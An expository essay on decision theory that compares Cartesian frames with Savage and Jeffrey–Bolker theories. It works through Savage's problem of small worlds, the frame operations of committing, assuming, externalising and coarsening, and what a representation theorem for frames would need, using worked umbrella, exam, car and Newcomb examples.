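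Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and changes the button example to show that expected utilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. We can simulate what happens day by day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pushed, because this is the probability that a random program halts.

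This is a good reply to the suggestion that working with events makes the calculations easy. It does not affect Demski's other claim, that an agent can have beliefs and preferences about events without first having them about worlds. Demski later acknowledged that the essay had combined these two points, and that assuming computability made the opposing view more extreme than necessary.

Cartesian frames avoid some of Demski's criticism because their worlds need not be physical descriptions of the universe and can be as coarse as "umbrella" and "none". A frame also has no utility function, but the difficulty returns if we add one. Suppose we coarsen C2 to these two worlds and use their desirabilities, 5.6 for "umbrella" and 8 for "none", as utilities. The expected utilities of the policies change as follows.

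| | four detailed worlds | two coarse worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | 5 | 5.6 |
| **never take it** | 5 | 8 |
| **take it only in rain** | 8 | 6.8 |
| **take it only in sun** | 2 | 6.8 |

With the coarse worlds, the walker would ignore her forecast and never take an umbrella. This is an example of Savage's problem of small worlds, which is that the best act in a simplified description of a decision may not be the best in a fuller one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help, since they make it easy to move between descriptions. But the function that turns detailed worlds into coarse ones does not show whether the best act will stay the same. In this example, the best act changes because being without an umbrella is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sun, and the coarse world "none" leaves out the weather.

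### Probability without control, and control without probability

Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives a probability that the walker takes her umbrella but doesn't specify whether taking it is up to her. A Cartesian frame specifies that it is. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately leaves out the probability, because the theory of frames is about what agents could do, not what they do or should do.

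We can calculate the expected utilities of the walker's policies (5, 5, 8 and 2) from just the probabilities of the columns and the utilities of the worlds. The desirability of having no umbrella also depends on how likely she is to follow each policy. Spohn would object to giving her probabilities for her own policies while she deliberates. Joyce and Rabinowicz would allow them. So would Elliott, who argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can have degrees of belief about acts they are considering.

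Some questions need both kinds of information. As Skyrms points out, Savage's theory cannot define a ratifiable act, because it has no probabilities for states given acts. Jeffrey's theory can define one only after someone has separated the acts from the states. The frame with eight worlds, together with the walker's probabilities and utilities, contains everything the definition requires. Her policy is not evidence about the weather, so whichever one she decides on, rain still has a probability of 0.5 and taking the umbrella only in rain is still best, which makes it her only ratifiable policy. When her only acts were "umbrella" and "none", both were ratifiable, so the test could not help her choose.

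## What can be done once the line between agent and environment can move?

We drew three frames separately for Newcomb's problem and compared them. Garrabrant and colleagues also define four operations that turn one frame into another. Committing deletes rows and assuming deletes columns. Externalising moves part of the agent's choice into the columns, and internalising moves part of the environment into the rows.

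### Deleting rows and columns

An agent commits by ruling out some of its own options. If the driver with three roads promises never to take the country road, she has only the seaside road and the highway left, and the possible weather conditions stay the same.

A commitment can also take away an agent's ability to observe. In C2 the walker has a forecast and four policies. If she commits to carrying an umbrella whenever it rains, she keeps the rows "always" and "only in rain". She can still observe rain, because these rows differ only when it is sunny, so any splice of them is one of the two. If she commits to ignoring the forecast, she keeps "always" and "never", which gives her C1, where she cannot observe rain.

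Deleting rows never raises the expected utility of the best option if the columns keep their probabilities. But people often make commitments for their effect on others, as when the walker's companion hears her promise and packs accordingly. Anyone who adds probabilities to the smaller frame has to include that effect.

An agent assumes something by deleting columns. If the walker in C3 assumes that there is no meteor, she deletes the column that has the same world in every row. This leaves C2, where she again controls whether she has an umbrella. This is closer to how people talk about control, since they don't usually think a possible meteor prevents a walker from deciding about her umbrella.

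The frame does not show how safe an assumption is, though. Deleting the meteor column never changes which row is best, but the walker could just as easily delete the rain column. On the original figures, she would then leave the umbrella at home (10 against 5), even though she thinks rain is more likely than sun.

It is harder to assume something that depends on what the agent does. In the exam student's repaired table, there are two ways she could assume that she will pass. If she keeps only the columns in which she passes whatever she does, she is left with "pass either way", and not studying is better by 5 to 1. If she deletes only the columns in which she fails whatever she does, "pass either way" and "pass only if I studied" remain, with probabilities 2/9 and 7/9. Studying is then worth 1 and not studying is worth

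2/9 × 5 + 7/9 × (−2) ≈ −0.44.

Garrabrant defines both operations. A student who uses the stricter one is back to the argument that no student should ever study.

### Moving a choice into the columns

Each of the walker's policies in C2 combines a decision about what to do in the sun with a decision about what to do in the rain. If she treats her rainy-day decision as given, the columns must specify that decision as well as the weather, which makes four columns. But what she would have done in the rain makes no difference on a sunny day, so the two sunny columns are identical and we can merge them.

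| | sun | rain with umbrella | rain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if sunny** | us | ur | nr |
| **none if sunny** | ns | ur | nr |

Suppose each row is an option (x, y) and each column is a possible environment z. Externalising y gives a frame with rows x and columns (y, z). Each combination of x, y and z leads to the same world as before, but y is now part of the environment.

The state now includes what the walker does when it rains. Savage's theory doesn't allow this within a single problem, because a state leaves out what the person decides and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage could define a new problem with the three columns as states and the four worlds as consequences. But for his theorem to apply, she would have to rank all 4³ = 64 functions from states to consequences, including some that leave her without an umbrella in the state "rain with umbrella".

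The agent in the redrawn frame controls nothing, because both rows contain ur and nr, just as every row of C3 contained the meteor. If she also assumes that it is sunny, she controls whether she has an umbrella.

Savage handles later decisions by including them in a plan, on the principle "Look before you leap". He admits that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess completely in this way, and that people must often put off a decision until it arises. Externalising is a compromise in which the later decision stays in the table, but the agent predicts it instead of choosing it.

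This can change what the agent should do now. Suppose the student can also decline to sit the exam, which is worth 0 to her. If she can settle now whether she will study, her best plan is to sit the exam and study, which is worth 0.1. If she externalises the decision about studying and thinks she is equally likely to study or not, sitting the exam is worth

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25,

so she should decline. She should sit it only if she is more than 6/7 sure that she will study.

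Both frames correctly describe the possible results. A student who reliably carries out her plans can treat studying as an option, while one who has abandoned many revision timetables would do better to predict whether she will study. She then risks using the prediction as an excuse not to study, even though studying is still up to her.

The student's frame also needs a probability that she will study. Spohn objected to assigning probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between. In this frame the student is choosing only whether to sit the exam, so predicting whether she will study later does not break Spohn's rule.

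### Plans, colleagues and time

Some decisions don't divide neatly into pairs. In a summary of Garrabrant's theory, Rohin Shah describes Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. Suppose she can cook curry or soup, or go out for noodles or pizza. If she externalises the decision between cooking and eating out, the remaining agent needs a plan for each case.

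| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **curry; noodles** | curry | noodles |
| **curry; pizza** | curry | pizza |
| **soup; noodles** | soup | noodles |
| **soup; pizza** | soup | pizza |

The agent in this frame is the part of Alice that carries out whichever decision she has made. If she had instead committed to eating out, her only options would be noodles and pizza, and a meal at home would be impossible.

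Internalising the decision gives Alice back her original choice among four meals. But internalising and externalising do not always undo each other. Suppose we start with C1, where the walker has no forecast, and internalise the weather. She now chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, so the frame has a single column and four rows, one for each world. If we then externalise the weather, she gets a plan for each kind of weather, and the result is C2, where she has a forecast.

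Starting from C2, the same two steps lead back to C2. Garrabrant proves that an agent can observe a fact exactly when internalising it and then externalising it gives back an equivalent frame, which provides another way to define observation. So when we externalise a decision by giving the rest of the agent a plan for each case, we assume that the rest of the agent can respond to the decision. That is reasonable for Alice, who knows whether she is cooking, but people often have to act without knowing what a colleague will do.

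In another of Shah's examples, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the possible worlds differ only in whether anyone presses it. As a team, they control which of these worlds results. In Alice's own frame, Bob's choice is part of the environment.

| | Bob presses | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Alice does not** | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that someone presses the button but cannot ensure that no one does. Bob's frame is the same with the names exchanged. These two frames do not determine the team's frame, because they would not change if a third person, Charlie, could also press the button. They would determine it if the worlds recorded who pressed the button.

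Alice is a subagent of the team. In general, one agent is a subagent of another if its choice, together with any other parties' choices, determines which of the larger agent's options is carried out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can always get from the larger agent to the subagent by having the larger agent commit to some of its options and then externalising part of the choice among them, though either step may change nothing.

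An agent's later self can be a subagent too. Suppose Alice plays white against Bob at chess, and each row of her frame is a strategy for the whole game. She cannot observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Externalising her first move gives a new frame whose agent chooses only her later moves and can observe Bob's first move. Shah describes the passage of time as a sequence of such frames, in which Alice controls less and observes more after each move.

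### Four columns become two

The operations so far keep the same set of worlds, but coarsening replaces them with less detailed ones. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the columns specify which snacks are available.

| | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
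| **do not ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two columns are identical. But suppose the person enjoys apples and oranges equally, at 2, and chocolate more, at 3. If the worlds record only this enjoyment, the first row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the second becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. Merging identical columns leaves two:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
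| **do not ask** | 2 | 2 |

The smaller frame has lost the difference between apples and oranges, which didn't matter to the choice. Asking for chocolate is at least as good in both columns and better in one.

### Jones buys a car

Most people who simplify a decision do not have the detailed table to check against, so they cannot tell directly whether Savage's problem of small worlds affects them.

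In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. "Owns a convertible" is an act with uncertain consequences, although a simple table would list it, like the other two options, as a certain consequence. The convertible is more fragile, and only a long holiday somewhere warm would make up for that. If illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency, Jones should not buy a car, and if there is going to be heavy inflation, either car is a good way to spend the money.

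Savage makes this precise by imagining a "grand world" that leaves nothing out. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and a small-world consequence is a grand-world act. He calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all seven postulates, and a true microcosm if the probabilities derived from choices within it also match those of the grand world.

Savage shows mathematically that these probabilities can differ, and a simpler example illustrates this. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer and a cold one equally likely. A week's use of a convertible is worth 15 to him if the summer is warm and 5 if it is cold, so it is worth 10 on average, and each further week is worth the same. He can bet on warm or cold weather, with a week's use of the car as the prize. The bet on warm weather is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and the bet on cold weather is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If he used the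 average value of the prize for both bets, he would wrongly value each at 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Now suppose that we apply Savage's method to Jones's choices among such bets. We would conclude that a week is worth 10 and that Jones gives warm weather a probability of 0.75. These numbers correctly rank every bet with weeks in the convertible as prizes, so none of those choices reveals the error. (To satisfy P6, the states would also have to specify the results of coin tosses.)

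The error matters when Jones uses the same probability for something else. Suppose he can bet on a warm summer for a prize worth 4 or on a cold one for a prize worth 6, and the weather does not affect the value of either prize. With the correct probability of 0.5 for a warm summer, the bets are worth 2 and 3, so he should bet on cold weather. With 0.75, they seem to be worth 3 and 1.5, so he would bet on warm weather instead.

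Savage's condition for avoiding this is that, for any two small-world consequences f and f′ and any small-world event B with positive probability,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′).

Learning that B has occurred must not change how much better one consequence is than the other. Jones's prizes don't meet this condition, because a week in the convertible is better than nothing by 15 given warm weather but by 10 overall. The numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery do, because they don't affect what a car is worth.

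If a small world satisfies the postulates, the condition need only hold for one pair of consequences that differ in value. Two outcomes with a fixed value throughout the grand world would be enough, much like the two constant acts that Gaifman and Liu assume. Savage admitted that this takes the grand world rather seriously. He thought the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm "remote", but he had no practical test for one and left the choice of small worlds to judgement and experience.

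*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows that Savage's axioms require people to maximise expected utility within each small world only if lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the axioms lead to other rules for small worlds, including some that economists had proposed as rivals to expected utility. Someone who seems to break Savage's axioms may therefore be following them in a larger problem that the observer has not modelled. Reconstructing the larger problem from the smaller ones is also hard. *Uncertainty from the Small to the Large* (2021) finds that choices in two separate small worlds reveal a person's beliefs about each, but that determining how she thinks the two are related is less straightforward.

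### Refining the model

In a 1999 book that Garrabrant and colleagues cite, Joyce responds by studying what happens as we refine a decision problem. Joyce requires a theory of choice to be partition invariant, so that adding detail doesn't change the value of any act. This holds if we value each coarse outcome at the average of its more detailed versions, given the act and the state. A week in the convertible would then count as 15 in Jones's bet on warm weather and 5 in the bet on cold weather, and both bets would be valued correctly at a probability of 0.5.

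This guarantee holds only if Jones has the right averages. He does not need to list every detail if he already has a good sense of how much he would enjoy a convertible in a warm summer. If he has never considered how the weather affects its value, he has no reason to use 15 instead of 10.

As hoped, frames help with small worlds as far as options are concerned. Coarsening changes the entries but keeps all the rows and columns, although some rows or columns may become identical.

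Utilities are less cooperative. Let p be the function from detailed worlds to coarse ones, and let u give the utilities of the detailed worlds. If u depends on nothing that p merges, we can give each coarse world a utility v such that u(w) = v(p(w)) for every detailed world w. Then, for every option a,

Σ P(e) × u(a · e) = Σ P(e) × v(p(a · e)),

where both sums run over the columns e. Every option has the same expected utility in both descriptions, whatever the probabilities are. The snack example meets this condition because the person enjoys apples and oranges equally.

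If the merged worlds differ in value, we need an average for each coarse world, and the right average may vary between options. Suppose the umbrella by the door is equally likely to be red, worth 6 to the walker, or blue, worth 4. If the colour is independent of both her policy and the weather, she can count "umbrella" as 5 in every row. But when we merged rain with sun in C2, the right value for the coarse world "none" depended on the row. It averaged 5 under "never take it" but was 10 under "take it only in rain", because she then went without an umbrella only in the sun. Using 8 in both rows led her to ignore her forecast.

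To calculate these averages, the walker needs to know how likely each merged world is under each option, and a frame contains no probabilities. So frames let us state the problem of small worlds precisely, but they don't solve it. Someone who has both the simple frame and the detailed one can see exactly which worlds the simplification merges.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that modern followers of Savage apply the theory in all circumstances, although Savage restricted it to small worlds. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, suggests the more modest approach of treating an expected-utility calculation as an argument by analogy, because people construct the small worlds it relies on. The calculation compares their decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy fails for Jones because the summer that decides the bet also changes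 the value of the prize, which does not happen to a gambler playing for money.

Giving up probabilities would not remove the difficulty. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) argues that supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, a rival account of decision-making, apply a double standard when they criticise probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small worlds.

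## Which assumptions of the decision matrix remain?

Every theory of choice has to simplify the world, and an agent who is part of the world needs a description that includes her. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) propose two requirements for such a description, which they call richness and austerity.

### Richness and austerity

Richness requires a theory to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including ones about herself, such as "I will take the umbrella". Austerity requires the theory to leave out whatever she thinks impossible, so that she never has to rank it. Herrmann also co-wrote the 2021 paper on Cartesian frames, but the post compares only Savage's theory with Jeffrey and Bolker's.

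Savage's theory fails both tests. It does not assign a probability to the walker taking her umbrella, and the rectangular field assumption requires her to rank acts she could not perform. The post's example is an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. Jeffrey–Bolker theory passes both tests, because acts are propositions with probabilities and the algebra can omit anything the agent rules out.

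In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one reader objected that Savage's theory can be rich too, if "state" means anything that determines the consequence once we know the act. A state can then include some facts about the agent, such as how a smoker's body reacts to smoking, but it can't include the act itself, because a state that specified the act would be compatible with only one row of the matrix.

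Cartesian frames meet half of the richness requirement. A frame can represent the proposition "she takes the umbrella" as a set of worlds, and the worlds can also record her policy or even her beliefs. But Herrmann and colleagues also want the agent to have degrees of belief in these propositions, and a frame doesn't include any. Frames do better on austerity, since they can omit any row and don't require the agent to rank anything. However, whoever builds the frame still has to choose columns that are compatible with every row.

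| | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker | Cartesian frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are the agent's acts propositions?** | no | yes | yes |
| **Do they have probabilities?** | no | yes | no |
| **Can the theory omit acts she thinks impossible?** | no | yes | yes |
| **Does it keep options she is certain to reject?** | yes | no | yes |

The last row of the table shows a drawback of austerity. A strictly austere theory leaves out any act the agent is certain to reject, so an agent who is sure of taking a ten-dollar bill over a five-dollar one cannot compare the two. Demski's *coherent care* has the same problem because it requires an agent's beliefs to match what the agent actually does, which gives every action the agent won't choose a probability of zero. A frame keeps a row for each act. If utility equals the dollar amount, taking the five is worth 5 and taking the ten is worth 10, however sure the agent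 is of the choice.

Herrmann and colleagues are willing to give up some claims about what would have happened. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and afterwards learns what was in both. When she says "I should have entered the other room", they think the useful part of her remark is a lesson about which room to enter next time. They admit that this approach doesn't work for every such claim. The agent with the two bills is one of the harder cases, because she needs to compare her options before she has anything to learn from, unless Jeffrey was right that nobody is certain what she will choose while she still faces the choice.

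Another reader thought richness was too strong an assumption. On each of seven days, someone chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets having chosen. The experimenter places the money at random on the first day, and afterwards always puts it in the envelope she did not choose the day before. She can't randomise, so she makes the same choice every day. If she thinks the money is equally likely to be in either envelope each day, she should expect to win $350. In fact she can win only on the first day, so her average winnings are $50. If she decides that the money is probably in the other envelope and chooses that one every day, the experimenter will keep putting it in the one she now avoids.

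Herrmann and colleagues reply that richness covers only beliefs the agent actually has, whether or not they are accurate, and that "today" needs a precise meaning. In a frame for this problem, the rows are the policies "always the first envelope" and "always the second", and the columns are the two places where the money might start. Each row contains one world where she wins $100 and one where she wins nothing. Valuing the policies requires only a probability for where the money starts, so the frame doesn't need one for "the money is in the first envelope today".

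### Every row still meets every column

Within any one frame, the agent is separate from the environment and every option is compatible with every column. Garrabrant replies that we can define many frames over the same worlds, including frames whose agents overlap. For example, a personal assistant can be part of both a company and its sales department without being part of its finance department.

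Redrawing the frame can also help when some combinations are impossible. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem always recognises a player who will take one box, but sometimes mistakes a player who will take both for one who will take one. The world 1E, where she takes one box and finds it empty, is then impossible. "Empty" cannot head a column, but these columns work:

| | full either way | full only if she takes one |
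|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1F | 1F |
| **take both** | 2F | 2E |

The same method works whenever every act is possible, with each column selecting one possible world for each act. So the rule that every row must meet every column does not limit which worlds a frame can contain. But it can require columns that nobody can check. If the player takes one box, she never learns which column she was in. Causal decision theorists would reject the frame because it also lets her ensure that the box is full by taking one box, although the predictor filled it before she chose.

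A Cartesian frame still contains a function from pairs of agent and environment options to worlds, although Demski and Garrabrant wrote that an embedded agent has to optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'". Garrabrant told Daniel Filan in the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* that the theory took as given both this function and the pairing of every agent option with every environment option, but that they seemed to come from something more basic. Garrabrant therefore studied finite factored sets, which describe a finite set of possibilities by a list of questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Garrabrant used them to derive notions of independence and time.

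### Free choice and physical laws

To use a frame, we assume that the agent can choose freely among its options. Shah points out that we therefore cannot apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws. If those laws and the initial state of the universe determine that it rains and the walker takes her umbrella, only one of the four worlds in her matrix is physically possible.

One reader of *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* asked where this freedom was supposed to be. In the essay, Garrabrant describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds. The walker's options are what she could do if she decided to, without any exception to the laws of physics. Savage and Jeffrey also need this sense of "could", so determinism is no more a problem for frames than for their theories.

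However, we can give such a perspective to almost anything. In Shah's example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and its environment is whether the ice sheets melt.

| | ice melts | ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **do not trap it** | neutral | cool |

Under the definitions, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot. Shah chose this example because it is unnatural, and warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame. "Reference frame" here means a point of view, not a Cartesian frame. The paper does not settle how to define reference frames rigorously or how to choose between them.

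Another reader raised a problem about how much detail the worlds include. The basic laws of physics, as this reader understood them, never turn two different complete states into the same one. So if each combination of a row and a column fixed the complete state of the universe, no two cells would contain the same world. An agent with two or more options then couldn't observe anything that might turn out either way, just as when the walker's worlds recorded her policy. To use the definition of observation, we have to leave some physical detail out of the worlds.

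A model can also leave out free choice altogether. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) includes a model, inspired by the idea of embedded agency, that treats actions and observations as a single random process with no outside input. Two histories lead to the same state of the model if they give the same probabilities for everything the agent will do and observe afterwards. Joint AIXI, the variant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, predicts its own actions but still selects them. If we modelled the walker as a process without outside input, the model would give a probability that she takes her umbrella, just as it would for rain, but would not list the actions she was free to choose.

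### A forecast that is usually right

As the coin bet showed, chance can enter a frame only through the columns or through worlds described too coarsely to record the result. Observation has no degrees, since an agent that lacks even one of the required policies does not count as observing the fact.

Suppose the walker has a forecast that is right nine times out of ten, whatever the weather.

| | rain, forecast rain | rain, forecast sun | sun, forecast sun | sun, forecast rain |
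|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **never take it** | nr | nr | ns | ns |
| **follow the forecast** | ur | nr | ns | us |
| **do the opposite** | nr | ur | us | ns |

She cannot observe rain, because no row gives her an umbrella in both rainy columns and none in both sunny ones. But on the original figures, with a probability of 0.6 for rain, following the forecast is worth

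0.54 × 5 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.04 × 5 = 6.5.

Her best act is worth 5 without a forecast and 7 with a perfect one, so this forecast gives her three quarters of the possible benefit. But she is no better informed about rain, by the definition of observation, than she was in C1.

If the worlds also include the forecast, she can observe whether it predicts rain. This is a natural way to represent imperfect information, but the matrix doesn't show how informative the forecast is. The matrix would be the same if the forecast were right only half the time and so useless to her.

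Garrabrant also mentions a looser definition, under which an agent can distinguish two incompatible propositions if, for any options a and b, it has an option that matches a when one proposition is true, matches b when the other is true, and matches either a or b in each remaining case. With the forecast recorded, the walker can distinguish "it rains, as forecast" from "it is sunny, as forecast". The definition ignores the days when the forecast is wrong, however many there are.

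### Facts the agent has not worked out

Logical uncertainty is being unsure what follows from the facts, even when you know all the relevant ones. Suppose the AI that has to say whether a number is prime receives 8,633, which is 89 × 97 and so is not prime in any possible world. A frame for this one number needs no column in which it is prime, so the AI can ensure a correct answer by saying "not prime" without thinking. The frame does not show whether the AI knows the answer or is guessing. We could add a column in which 8,633 is prime, but its entries would not be possible worlds.

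An embedded agent that runs a deterministic program may not know what it will choose until it has finished calculating, even though its choice follows from the program and the inputs. Garrabrant's *Category-theory-first approaches* calls connecting frames to logical uncertainty "a major open problem", because a frame starts from a set of possible worlds, including unrealised ones. Savage's and Jeffrey's theories don't solve it either, because their probability functions give every logical truth a probability of 1.

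### Adding probabilities and utilities

Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and utilities to future work, but one use they propose for frames requires both. They want to judge a group and its members by the same standard, such as maximising expected utility, to study whether rational people can form an irrational group. Frames describe what the group and its members can do, but not their probabilities or utilities.

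Probabilities combine with morphisms quite neatly. Take a morphism (g, h) from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆), and suppose we have a probability for each column of D. Give each column e of C the total probability of the columns of D that h sends to e. Then for every option a in C,

Σ P(f) × u(g(a) ⋆ f) = Σ P(f) × u(a · h(f)) = Σ P(e) × u(a · e),

where the first two sums run over the columns of D and the last over the columns of C. The first step uses the equation that defines a morphism, and the second groups the columns that h sends to the same place. Each option therefore has the same expected utility as its counterpart.

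The difficulty is that the agent of C may not have these probabilities. The driver with two roads illustrates this. One of her morphisms, from the frame without rain to the original frame, matches both roads with the highway and every kind of weather with cloud. The calculation therefore gives cloud a probability of 1 in the smaller frame, where both roads are then worth 5. But if her original probabilities were 0.1 for rain, 0.1 for cloud and 0.8 for sun, ruling out rain leaves her with 1/9 for cloud and 8/9 for sun. The seaside road is then worth

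1/9 × 5 + 8/9 × 7 ≈ 6.78.

For a morphism to preserve the expected utilities that agents actually assign, the agents' probabilities must match in this way. Requiring this would exclude some of the morphisms Garrabrant uses to compare the strength of agents.

### What a representation theorem would need

The simplest way to add probabilities and utilities is to assume them. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran defends an alternative to the orthodox view that preferences are fundamental, but does not claim to refute that view. One advantage of the alternative is that a theorist can respond to a problem case by changing part of the theory instead of starting again. Assuming probabilities and utilities would suit frames, since anyone who builds a frame already has to specify its options, environments and worlds.

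Anyone who shares Savage's distrust of introspection will want to derive the probabilities and utilities from preferences. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a representation theorem for Cartesian frames. The main obstacle is that the rows of a frame may give the agent too little to rank. In C1 the walker has only two options, and her preference between them is compatible with many probabilities and utilities.

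The walker could also rank rows that the frame omits, as Savage requires. Gaifman and Liu's version of his theory involves fewer impossible acts, but it still requires free splicing, so she would have to rank policies that depend on a forecast she doesn't have. Or she could rank propositions about the worlds, as in Jeffrey–Bolker theory. That would require propositions that can always be divided further, and it would assign probabilities to her own acts. The columns would get probabilities only if the worlds recorded which column was actual, and she would still have to choose between the evidential and causal rules.

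*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from the observation that most interesting decisions do not come with a list of states or outcomes. Its theorem, which derives both from an agent's ranking of short programs, may be the closest existing model for a theorem about frames, which might derive the columns in a similar way. But the programs include ones like "if it will rain, take the umbrella, else leave it". If they were all rows of a frame whose worlds recorded the weather, the walker could observe whether it was going to rain. She can do so in C2, but in C1 she would again have to rank options she does not have.
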